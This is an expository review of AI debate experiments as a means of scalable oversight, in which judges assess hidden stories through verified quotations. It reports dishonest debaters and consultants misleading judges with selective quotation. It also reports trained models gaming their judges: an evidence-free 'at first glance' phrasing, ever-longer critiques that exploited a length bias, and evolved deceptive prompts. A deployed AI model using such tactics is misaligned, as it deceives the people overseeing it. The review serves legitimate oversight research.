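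Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* that training can also make accuracy misleading. For example, if sea and sky are equally common in photographs of boats and islands, neither indicates which one a picture shows. But if a helper shows the judge only sea for boats and only sky for islands, the judge can learn this code and name every picture correctly. An adversary can break the code by showing the sky from a boat picture, provided that the judge sees one piece of evidence at a time and doesn't know who sent it. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case where a similar code still works in debate, because the judge sees both sides' evidence together.

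The 2018 debaters also had an unrealistic advantage, because their search program could query the judge about any set of pixels in the test images. A trained model would have to predict the judge's reaction, so it could miss the pixel that refutes a lie or fail to find the lie in the first place. The experiment doesn't show which mistake would be more common.

### From pixels to descriptions

*Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (2022) uses debate to explain why a classifier made a particular prediction, not to test whether truth wins. Adhikari and Lapata (2025) return to accuracy in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, but replace revealed pixels with words. Two models that can see an image argue before a language-model judge that cannot. The judge reads each debater's description of the image and two rounds of argument, none of which is guaranteed to be true.

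The debaters defend their own answers and debate only when those answers differ. In disagreements involving the weakest of the four models tested, that model's answers were right 30.7% of the time, while the judge was right 46.5% of the time after consultancy and 59.3% after debate. For the strongest model, the figures were 55.0%, 59.9% and 60.5%, so the judge did only slightly better after debate than after consultancy.

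These gains don't contradict the hidden-coin proof, because the debaters argue for answers they reached by looking at the image, so their arguments depend partly on what it shows. Training them only to win could weaken that dependence.

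## Human debaters quoting a story the judge cannot see

Like a revealed pixel, a verified quotation is genuine, but the debater still chooses which words to show and where to stop.

### Persuading with single sentences

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) tested how persuasive selected quotes can be without any added argument. For each possible answer to a reading-comprehension question, a program picked the sentence from the passage that it predicted would most raise a question-answering model's confidence in that answer. People then answered the question after reading one such sentence instead of the passage.

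On exam questions with four possible answers, people who saw no quoted sentence chose the correct answer 52.5% of the time and any given wrong answer 15.8% of the time. When the most persuasive program quoted a sentence to support an answer, people chose that answer 74.6% of the time if it was correct and 31.1% of the time if it was wrong. Genuine quotes therefore almost doubled how often people chose a wrong answer. The gap between correct and wrong answers grew only from 36.7 points to 43.5, so most of it came from what readers already found plausible.

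Readers did better when they saw the sentences for all four answers together. In one passage, the stated cause of many big fires is carelessness, but cigarettes, dry grass and hay that ignites by itself also appear. Each answer's sentence persuaded people who read it alone, but people who read all four chose carelessness. With the best selection methods, readers who saw competing sentences, about 3 of a passage's 18, were right 73.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for readers of the whole passage. Competition explains only part of this accuracy, because readers were right 69.7% of the time when sentences were chosen just for their similarity to the question.

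### Adding arguments

Michael and colleagues let people choose the quotations and argue about them. The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with six years of experience in Jewish legal reasoning. They acted as both debaters and judges, and produced 413 debates and consultancies about science fiction stories from QuALITY between February and August 2023.

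At the start of a debate, the judge reads the question and two answers and gives each answer a probability. In 91% of debates, these opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so an unaided judge would have been close to guessing. The debaters then write their opening statements without seeing each other's. In later rounds, the judge comments or asks questions and the debaters reply in turn. The judge sees neither reply until both are ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who they were.

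Each debater has 750 characters per turn, and up to 250 of them can be verified quotation, which the judge sees highlighted in yellow. The stories average 27,700 characters, so the verified quotations in a round cover at most about 1.8% of a story. Debaters can also type out passages without the highlighting, but then the judge cannot verify that the text is genuine. A side panel lists the verified quotations in the order they appear in the story.

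The judge decides when to stop, and receives a score of

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability the judge gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. For example, a judge who gives the correct answer 90% after two extra rounds scores log₂(0.9) − 0.10, or about −0.25. If the judge had given that 90% to the wrong answer, the score would have been −3.42. Stopping at once with 50% on each answer scores −1.

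Judges maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. The penalty for extra rounds discourages them from continuing until the debaters have revealed the whole story. Debaters' scores depend on the probability the judge gives to their answer, with no penalty for length, so a losing debater has no reason to end the debate quickly.

### Better verdicts from fewer quotations

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round, in characters (limit 500) | Average judge score |
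|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.04). The honest side won 84% of debates and the dishonest side 16%, a truth advantage of 68 points across the group. Michael and colleagues estimate that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct.

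Debates had 68% as many rounds as consultancies, but debaters wrote more per round. Multiplying the averages gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy, so the judge had only about 11% less to read. The difference in quoted evidence was larger. Debates used 61% as much as consultancies, revealing 3.5% of the story on average compared with 5.8%.

Elasky and colleagues credit the retrieval of evidence with some of debate's success on hidden passages, and it probably explains much of the improvement over guessing. But the amount of evidence cannot explain why debate beat consultancy, because consultants quoted more. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants needed more quotations because the judge had no other reason to believe them. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it, as in the cat-or-dog game.

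Human consultants who defended the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, so if consultants defended the right and wrong answers equally often, judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest.

The judges' scores are less impressive than their accuracy. Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge scored better than −1, the score for stopping immediately and reporting 50% confidence, and it was only slightly better. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% confidence would average about −0.63 before the penalty for extra rounds. The actual judges lost points by being confidently wrong. When they reported at least 95% confidence after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

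### Why an opponent did not help against GPT-4

When GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, replaced the human debaters, Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 lied poorly, and judges were right 87% of the time when it was a dishonest consultant but only 74% when it was an honest one. Participants found that asking it to summarize the story or discuss the other answer often exposed its lies. An opponent had little to add because judges could already catch most lies.

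GPT-4 was also a poor opponent. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. In one debate, both copies of the model cited the same line in each of the first five rounds. The judge called the argument "circular" and ended the debate with a 65% probability on the correct answer.

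Replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that greater skill makes debate more reliable and consultancy less so. But the comparison covers only two levels of skill, and neither change was statistically significant on its own. GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may also have made it less effective at lying, in which case it differed from the people in more than skill.

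### What went wrong when judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, allowing more than one cause per session. Judging from the percentages, there were about 24 failed debates and 25 failed consultancies, so each case counts for roughly four percentage points.

| Problem | Failed debates | Failed consultancies |
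|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | does not apply | 52% |
| Honest side missed an important argument or piece of evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not respond to the other debater | 21% | 0% |

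The most common problem in consultancy was that the consultant revealed evidence selectively, which the judge could overcome only by knowing what to ask for. In debate, the decisive evidence stayed hidden mainly when the honest debater failed to use it.

Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to miss less evidence, but more skilled consultants to hide it better. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too. The labels cover only failures, so they do not show how often an honest debater missed evidence and still won.

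Some of the judges' mistakes look easier to fix. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters could not answer the judge's final reasoning. Requiring one more round in these cases would let them do so.

### The invoice in "The Cool War"

Michael and colleagues published a debate and a consultancy on the same question, which they chose because the debate succeeded and the consultancy failed. The question is why Pashkov, a Soviet agent in Fetler's *The Cool War* (1963), sells small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the incorrect one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

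The dishonest debater had a strong quotation from the scene where Pashkov meets the Cubans and tells them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a later scene in which Pashkov hears about the Cubans' arrest and their complaint that "a fat little Russian" has framed them. The judge mistakenly thought this evidence did not mention arms and gave the correct answer a probability of only 30%.

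In the second round, the honest debater pointed out that the quotation mentioned a cache of arms, and showed that Pashkov describes himself as "short and fat". The judge moved to 60%, but still wanted to know how anyone had framed the Cubans, and asked the dishonest debater for the full passage about the sale.

The next quotations supplied the missing connection. The honest debater quoted the sentence in which Pashkov leaves an invoice "he had lifted from the Cubans" in a stolen car, and a later report that it was found there. At the judge's request, the dishonest debater quoted the moment during the sale when Pashkov pockets the invoice. The judge moved to 99% on the honest debater's answer, explaining that that debater's evidence came later in the story and that the opponent had not contested it. The final score was about −0.11, and would have been −1.74 if the judge had stopped after the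 first round.

In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the same line about a disturbance. The judge eventually asked what evidence someone arguing for the other answer would use. The consultant quoted the report of the arrests but stopped just before the Cubans' claim that they had been framed. Another of the consultant's quotations begins after Pashkov plants the invoice, with only one sentence of Fetler's text in between.

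Every highlighted word was genuine, but the quotations did not show the judge what came just before or after them. The judge used two more rounds to see the first and last 500 characters of the story, which did not help. After 11 rounds, the judge assigned a 60% probability to the wrong answer, while suspecting that the consultant was hiding evidence. That verdict scored about −1.82.

### What an opponent can do with a quotation

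A persistent judge can sometimes obtain evidence that a debater has left out, even without an opponent to quote it. In a consultancy about a story called "Muck Man", the question was whether the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person with a body altered for life on another planet, was superhuman powers or a shorter prison sentence. The consultant defending superhuman powers quoted the words on either side of a gap. The judge noticed the gap from the word numbers attached to the quotations and demanded the missing text, which was "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge then reached the correct answer, but this took nine rounds, and Michael and colleagues describe the success as atypical. An opponent who had read the story could have quoted the missing words straight away, without the judge having to suspect that anything was missing.

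Opponents can also supply the context that a misleading quotation leaves out. One debate was about whether Perat, a telepathic officer, trusted a woman named Evelyn or had manipulated her by reading her true thoughts. The dishonest debater quoted a sentence saying that Perat never took "his probe from her mind". The honest debater continued the quotation with "it was not too difficult to elude the probe", which undermined the inference that Perat knew what she was thinking.

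Debaters can accept the same quotation and still disagree about what it shows. In "Volpla", a scientist secretly breeds flying creatures as a practical joke on the world and lies to his son about them. The dishonest debater argued that the scientist lies because explaining a joke ruins it, and quoted a passage about his pleasure in watching people be surprised. The honest debater replied that the passage showed only that the scientist needed secrecy. The judge agreed, and remarked that even the dishonest debater's arguments supported the other side.

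The honest debater can still lose. In the debate about Perat, the honest debater also claimed that another woman had killed Evelyn's father. The opponent exposed this as a lie, and the judge assigned 99% probability to the wrong answer. In another debate, the honest debater misread where some stolen emeralds were hidden, and the judge treated the mistake as a lie. Irving and colleagues had proposed that a debater caught lying should lose. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because their debaters could make mistakes, but judges still usually ruled against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This practice favors truth only if honest debaters stick to the facts and read carefully.

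### How far the result extends

Nineteen people is a small group, and the judges varied in skill. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged. Michael and colleagues also did not assign sessions to conditions fully at random. They introduced consultancy in June, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed over that time. Some stories and questions appeared more than once.

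The difference between debate and consultancy remained statistically significant after adjusting for the judge's identity, but only barely (*p* = 0.0487). Outcomes varied about as much within a single story or question as across the whole dataset, so the choice of stories probably did not cause the result. Practice may still have favored debate, because participants were already experienced at human debate but still learning how to handle consultancy when regular feedback sessions began.

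Requiring consultants to lie half the time also helps debate in the comparison. If a consultant defended the correct answer 84% of the time, a judge who always believed the consultant would do as well as the judges of these debates. Michael and colleagues accept that a real model might be right more than half the time, but they chose the even split so that neither answer would be more likely to be correct at the outset. The value of an opponent is clearest when the consultant is lying. Judges were right in 60% of consultancies with a dishonest human consultant, compared with 84% of debates, which always included a dishonest debater.

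The study used only fiction, about which the judges had no strong prior opinions, so it did not test whether debate works against an existing belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later found that debate outperformed consultancy when human judges assessed real claims about COVID-19. The judges in the fiction study also needed the debaters only because the experimenters had hidden a story that anyone could read in under an hour. Earlier experiments that let judges skim the story found no significant benefit from debate. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the project, Bowman called for harder questions, on which careful judges with plenty of resources would still have to rely on the debaters.

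A stronger liar might also have found tactics that these debaters missed. Michael and colleagues say this is hard to tell from the transcripts, because they would have to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it. Verified quotations were available in every condition, so the study cannot show how much verification contributed. A later experiment with language models tested this by removing the quotations.

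## Language models quoting a hidden story

Khan and colleagues also hid a science fiction story from the judge, but they used language models as debaters, so the researchers could rerun the debates without the quotations or any other part. They ran the experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, which is now several generations old.

### How the software checks a quotation

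A debater marks each quotation with a pair of tags. Software searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels the quotation verified if it finds one and unverified if it doesn't. It doesn't check text in ordinary quotation marks. The judge gets an explanation of the labels and an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

The debaters' instructions also explain the system, encourage each debater to point out when the other offers no quotations, and warn that repeating a quotation earns no credit.

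Debates last three rounds. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, up to 150 words each. A consultant gets 300 words per round, so the judge reads at most 900 words in either format. Before each argument, the debaters plan in a private scratchpad. Their instructions suggest giving the judge background in the first round, attacking the opponent's case in the second and answering the opponent's attack in the third.

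To make the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, Khan and colleagues used best-of-16 sampling:

1. The debater writes 16 versions of its next argument.
2. The software labels the quotations in each version.
3. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which has not seen the story, reads each version beside a placeholder argument for the other side and estimates how likely it would be to choose the debater's answer.
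4. The version with the highest estimate goes into the debate.

Nothing in this procedure depends on which answer is correct. It selects for persuasiveness alone, whichever side the debater is on.

### Results with model and human judges

| Condition | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge with the full story | 92.5% | about 89% |

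The human judges were 21 paid workers, selected from 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. They gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The unaided judges answered a separate set of 24 questions, because nobody could see the same question twice. The 89% figure comes from Pang and colleagues' readers, who also answered different questions. Khan and colleagues expect that people with the full story would do better than 89% on their own questions, which they had filtered for clear answers.

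Since each debate is between two copies of the same model, these accuracies give a truth advantage of about 51 points with the model judge and 76 with human judges. The debaters and questions were the same for both, so the difference comes from the judges. Human judges could ask questions between rounds in half of their debates, but this did not affect accuracy.

Human judges were also good at knowing when to trust their own verdicts. In debates without questions from the judge, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges on the same question raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, depending on the method.

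The human judges' mistakes resembled those in Michael and colleagues' study. In 74% of failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of failed debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that clearly proved its answer or disproved its opponent's claim. In 26% of them, the correct answer was hard to show with quotations.

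### Removing the quotations or the arguments

Khan and colleagues then tested what the quotations contributed. They ran debates and consultancies in which the models could use only quotations, only arguments in their own words, or the usual mix of both. GPT-4-Turbo played every role, with best-of-16 sampling for the debaters and consultants. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Accuracy with the mix was in between, but well below accuracy with quotations alone.

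Quotations therefore helped the honest side. The debaters' own prose helped the dishonest side because, as Khan and colleagues explain, a model defending the wrong answer can lie more easily when it doesn't have to quote. It can also add its own words to a quotation to tell the judge what the quotation supposedly means.

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, which used a similar checking tool, gives an example from a debate about whether a character named Dan takes an alien called Blote to a time machine factory or to a prison. The correct answer is the prison. The dishonest debater produced a verified quotation in which Blote, on arrival, says, "Ah, this must be the assembly area," and admires the machines' "bar-type construction". The debater then presented this as confirmation that they had reached the factory. Blote seems to be admiring the bars of a cell. A judge who saw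 only the quotation might have wondered about the bars, but the debater's own prose gave an innocent explanation for them.

If the word limits stayed the same, debaters who could only quote had more room for evidence than those who used the mixture, which might account for part of the improvement. The judge in this comparison was also always a model. People may need more explanation, as the judge of the debate about the Cubans' invoice did, and Khan and colleagues kept the mixture in their main experiments partly because people find it easier to read. Even so, 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

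Removing the quotations takes away both the story's words and the label saying they are genuine. To test the label separately, Khan and colleagues took finished debates on 150 questions and changed only the labels on one side's quotations, from verified to unverified. With an early version of the judge's instructions, this had almost no effect on accuracy, and GPT-4-Turbo accepted the quotations as genuine whatever their label. With stricter instructions, accuracy rose when the dishonest debater's quotations were labelled unverified and fell when the honest debater's were.

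Checking quotations helps only if the judge acts on the result, which model judges did not do by default. Even with strict instructions, they sometimes gave weight to unverified quotations. Khan and colleagues call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whatever it is told.

A judge who does act on the labels will also act on mistaken ones. In the debate about Dan and Blote, the honest debater's best evidence was a passage containing the words "This is where they do time" and a description of a barred door. The software labelled this passage unverified but verified all of the dishonest debater's quotations. The Anthropic tool labelled quotations unverified even when the copying errors in them were harmless, so an honest debater who copies carelessly can lose the benefit of having the evidence.

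### Measuring the truth advantage in a tournament

Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters to see how truth's advantage changes with the debaters' skill. These were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two of Anthropic's Claude models. Some used best-of-*N* sampling with different numbers of candidates, and others revised their arguments after reading criticism from another copy of the model.

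Each debater faced four opponents of similar strength. Every pair debated each of 291 questions twice, swapping sides the second time so that neither gained from defending the easier answer. The 40 pairings produced 80 win rates. Khan and colleagues then found the two Elo ratings for each debater that best predicted these win rates.

Debaters had higher Elo ratings when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, and the gap was larger for more persuasive debaters. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. By the Elo formula, the main experiment's 76% accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 200 points.

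Selecting for persuasiveness could favor the truth because the best available case for a correct answer is usually better than the best case for an incorrect one. A weak debater may not find either case. As debaters improve, both cases get stronger, but the dishonest debater runs out of genuine supporting passages sooner. The debaters' use of quotations fits this explanation. Weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations or repeat old ones, while stronger debaters used longer quotations, and more of their quotations passed the check.

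Some of the improvement may be specific to the judge. The same model selected the best of the 16 arguments and judged the debates. When Khan and colleagues used a different version of GPT-4 to select the arguments, judge accuracy was lower and less closely related to debater skill. But Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged the same debates more accurately when the debaters were more skilled, even though the arguments had not been selected to persuade those models. In a smaller trial, human judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo.

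More rounds of debate did not improve accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo was as accurate after one or two rounds as after six, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell after the second. If truth's advantage came mainly from honest debaters exposing their opponents' mistakes, more rounds should have raised accuracy. Khan and colleagues suspect that honest debaters failed to find the best quotations for the later rounds.

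### Why persuasive consultants made judges less accurate

In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive consultants, and those defending the wrong answer improved more than those defending the right one. The researchers suggest that training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room for improvement in arguing for incorrect ones.

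There is also an arithmetical reason. Suppose a consultant persuades the judge with probability *c* when the assigned answer is correct and *i* when it is incorrect. If each happens half the time, then

judge accuracy = 1/2 + (*c* − *i*)/2.

The consultant's overall success rate is (*c* + *i*)/2. As this approaches 100%, so must both *c* and *i*, which means accuracy must approach 50%. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was fairly close to that point, agreeing with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). At 90% agreement and 54% accuracy, a judge would accept 94% of the correct answers and 86% of the incorrect ones.

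Debate has no such ceiling, because only one debater can win. If both become equally persuasive, the judge still has to choose one and can base that choice on who has the better evidence.

A judge who is too ready to agree therefore makes consultancy look especially bad. Human judges were harder to persuade and reached 78% accuracy in consultancy, so debate's lead was 10 points with them and 22 with the model judge.

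### A first attempt at training debaters

Best-of-16 sampling selects the most persuasive of the arguments a model already produces, but training can teach it new ones. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes training versions of Claude 2 to debate hidden texts from QuALITY. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had struggled to respond to an opponent. Debaters could quote as much of the text as they liked.

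Radhakrishnan trained the debaters with reinforcement learning, rewarding each argument by how strongly the judge preferred its answer to the other one. At the same time, he trained the judge to predict the correct answers from the arguments. He used 1,586 questions for training and 500 others for testing.

| Stage of judge training | Judge accuracy with arguments | Unaided judge |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.1% | 67.2% |
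| Halfway | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| End | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The debaters became better at winning, and Radhakrishnan's impression from about 30 debates was that they also found better evidence. But judge accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' skill. The figures in the table average over debaters of different strengths at each stage, so the 4.6-point rise reflects the judge's training.

These debates could raise the judge's accuracy by less than Khan and colleagues' debates could, because the judge was already right about two-thirds of the time without a debate. This may be partly because some of the texts were nonfiction. One question was about how a US president could conduct an affair, and a model can make a reasonable guess at that without reading the article.

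In early runs, before Radhakrishnan began training the judge, the debater learned to introduce the wrong answer by conceding that the right one might appear correct "at first glance" but saying that a closer look favored its own. The judge favored this phrasing, which contains no evidence and would work equally well for any answer. Training the judge alongside the debater solved the problem but required questions with known answers.

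### Trained debaters and trained consultants

Arnesen and colleagues found that training Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to debate could make a judge more accurate even when the judge stayed fixed. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had first trained to imitate human verdicts from earlier experiments. Before that training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time. The training made it less likely to agree with them and made its confidence more realistic.

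The debates had two rounds. To produce training examples, the debater wrote two alternative first-round speeches, then two alternative follow-ups to each. The judge reported its confidence in the debater's answer for each of the four resulting versions of the debate. The score for a first-round speech was the average confidence across the two versions that contained it.

The training then taught the model to prefer the better speech of each pair. If the judge's confidence was *C*₁ after one speech and *C*₂ after the other, the model's target probability of preferring the first was

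1 / (1 + e^(−7(*C*₁ − *C*₂))).

For example, if one speech led to 80% confidence and the other to 60%, the target was about 80%. If two speeches were almost equally convincing, the target was close to 50%, so the model learned little from trivial differences. Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants, who argue without an opponent, in a similar way. Training did not use the correct answers for either the debaters or the consultants.

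Both kinds of training made the models more persuasive. The debater's win rate against versions of itself from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%, and the consultant went from persuading the judge 36% of the time to about 50%. On 433 test questions, the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters (*p* < 10⁻⁶), but no more accurate with the trained consultants.

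The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words than it had at the start of training. The trained consultant used 70% fewer quotations, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted text in its second speech repeated its first speech.

The debaters' improvements also carried over to another judge better than the consultants' did. Across the stages of training, the debaters' win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o correlated at 0.98. The correlation for consultants was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit one judge's preferences.

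Arnesen and colleagues suggest that competition discourages tactics such as repetition and unsupported claims, because these look worse beside an opponent's better evidence. A consultant has no opponent, so there is no other speech to compare theirs with. This effect of competition would also explain why the debaters learned to quote more without being directly rewarded for it.

### Evidence or rebuttal

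Debate differs from consultancy in several ways, and Arnesen and colleagues added two kinds of consultancy to separate these differences. In "ensembled" consultancy, the judge scores the consultant for each answer separately, and the experimenters combine the scores. In "double" consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's.

| Condition | Judge accuracy | What it adds to the condition above |
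|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | A case for each answer |
| Double consultancy | 75% | Both cases side by side |
| Debate | 77% | Debaters who see each other's arguments and trained against an opponent |

Seven of the nine points by which debate beat single consultancy came from letting the judge compare a case for each answer. At most two came from the debaters' responses to each other, and some of that may have come from their training. One-round debates, which left no room for rebuttal, produced verdicts as accurate as those from longer debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the debaters weren't refuting each other properly or the judge was ignoring the rebuttals.

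This agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding that the judge did best with quotations alone. In both experiments, truth's advantage seems to have come mostly from showing the judge the best evidence for each side. Human debaters made better use of their opponents' arguments, for instance by quoting words that an opponent had cut from a quotation, so the result may reflect what models could do in 2024.

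Arnesen and colleagues also divided the questions by difficulty, counting a question as easy if the debater would have chosen the correct answer before the self-play training. Judges were right in 82.5% of debates on easy questions and 65.7% on hard ones. Because the debaters were identical, truth's advantage was 65 points on easy questions and 31 on hard ones. Much of the advantage therefore depended on the question's difficulty, though debate led single consultancy by 9 points on both easy and hard questions.

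### Later tests

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran Khan and colleagues' published code on 40 questions, using GPT-4-Turbo without best-of-16 sampling. The judge answered 40% of the questions correctly unaided, 82.5% after a debate and 85% with the full story. With a consultant, the judge was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer and 32.5% when it defended the incorrect one. These average 65%, but Fleming reports 57.5%.

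The sample is small, and the debate figure has a standard error of about 6 points. Still, debate did well without any selection for persuasiveness, which suggests the selection was not essential to the main result.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, also used hidden QuALITY stories, with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They improved the debaters' prompts instead of retraining the models, starting with 35 short prompts in seven categories, including rational argument, appeals to authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, a tournament eliminated the half of the prompts that persuaded judges least, and a model wrote new prompts based on the remaining ones.

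In a test with the smallest model and 10 questions, the correlation between a prompt's Elo rating and judge accuracy was 0.89. That figure includes deliberately bad prompts, which Reedi and colleagues kept for comparison, so it may reflect the difference between incompetent and competent debaters more than differences among the best ones.

In another run, with 100 questions, prompts based on rational argument led for most of the run, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. If the tournament had ended a few generations earlier, the rational prompts would have finished ahead. Some of the original deceptive prompts told the model to lie or invent data. Reedi and colleagues warn that selecting only for persuasion can encourage deception.

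More recent work on training has moved to problems that the judge can see. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems and criticize the solutions before a weaker judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time. The judge preferred longer arguments, although the extra length did not make them more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo had the same weakness in 2023, so Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments.

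### A story the judge cannot check

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without it, they write, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. In the debate about Dan and Blote, for example, the dishonest debater could describe a visit to the factory in convincing detail, with made-up dialogue. The honest debater could deny this, but the dishonest debater could deny the honest account just as firmly.

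The arguments-only condition comes closest to testing this, and it produced the least accurate verdicts. It is only a partial test, because the models' honesty training may have made them worse at inventing such a story. Models arguing for the wrong answer sometimes conceded, even when instructed not to. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because its long stories usually contain some genuine support for a wrong answer, which made the models more willing to argue for it.

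They expect useful debates on other subjects to need different kinds of checkable evidence, such as simulations for mathematics and experimental data for physics. A scientific debate might need evidence from a whole published literature instead of one short story. Stronger models may also use information from their training that they cannot trace to any source, and a quotation tool cannot verify it.

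## What changes when the judge can read the source

A judge who has never seen a story will learn something from almost any honest quotation. If debate helps only by supplying quotations, it should help less when the judge can open the story. A year before the first hidden-story debates, researchers at New York University and Stony Brook University ran two studies in which judges could open the story but did not have time to read all of it.

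### Ninety seconds with the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words from a draft of QuALITY. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a tempting wrong one, in up to 500 characters with one to three supporting quotations. Neither replied to the other. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had defended, and the bonus was five times larger for wrong answers because those are harder to defend.

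The 194 judges were online workers. They had 90 seconds with the full story, then 30 more to choose an answer. They saw either the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. Clicking a quotation took them to its place in the story. The judges rotated through these conditions but never saw the same question twice.

Parrish and colleagues break down accuracy by how they chose the wrong answer for each question. They chose one that had fooled most of QuALITY's hurried readers or one that most people who had read the whole story considered the best decoy. About half of the questions met both criteria.

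| Whom the wrong answer tempted | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. With the arguments added, accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower, which Parrish and colleagues treat as no clear effect. Quotations also reduced the median judge's answer time from 69 seconds to 54.

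The judges' habits may explain why the arguments did not help. In a survey of 91 judges, those who read the quotations were more accurate, but reading the arguments made no difference. Almost a quarter said they had ignored the arguments because they distrusted them. Judges also slightly preferred longer arguments, by about 1.2 points for every ten extra words, but this did not favor correct answers because the arguments for them were no longer than the others.

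Another explanation Parrish and colleagues offer is that neither argument addressed the other's weaknesses. A judge who reads two independent cases has to find the flaws alone. The researchers suggest that debate might need several turns before it helps.

### Adding counterarguments and more time

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested this later the same year. A new group of writers wrote counterarguments to the existing arguments and could add more quotations. The judges were the stronger half of 32 freelancers and had up to five minutes for each judgment. Every judge had the story and the quotations, so the study tested only what the arguments added. Judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counterarguments.

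Judges could also abstain. At first, the payments made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. Parrish and colleagues later raised this threshold to 75% because judges were overconfident. The table shows the judges' final answers, and its last column leaves out abstentions.

| Threshold for answering | What judges saw with the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when they answered |
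|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
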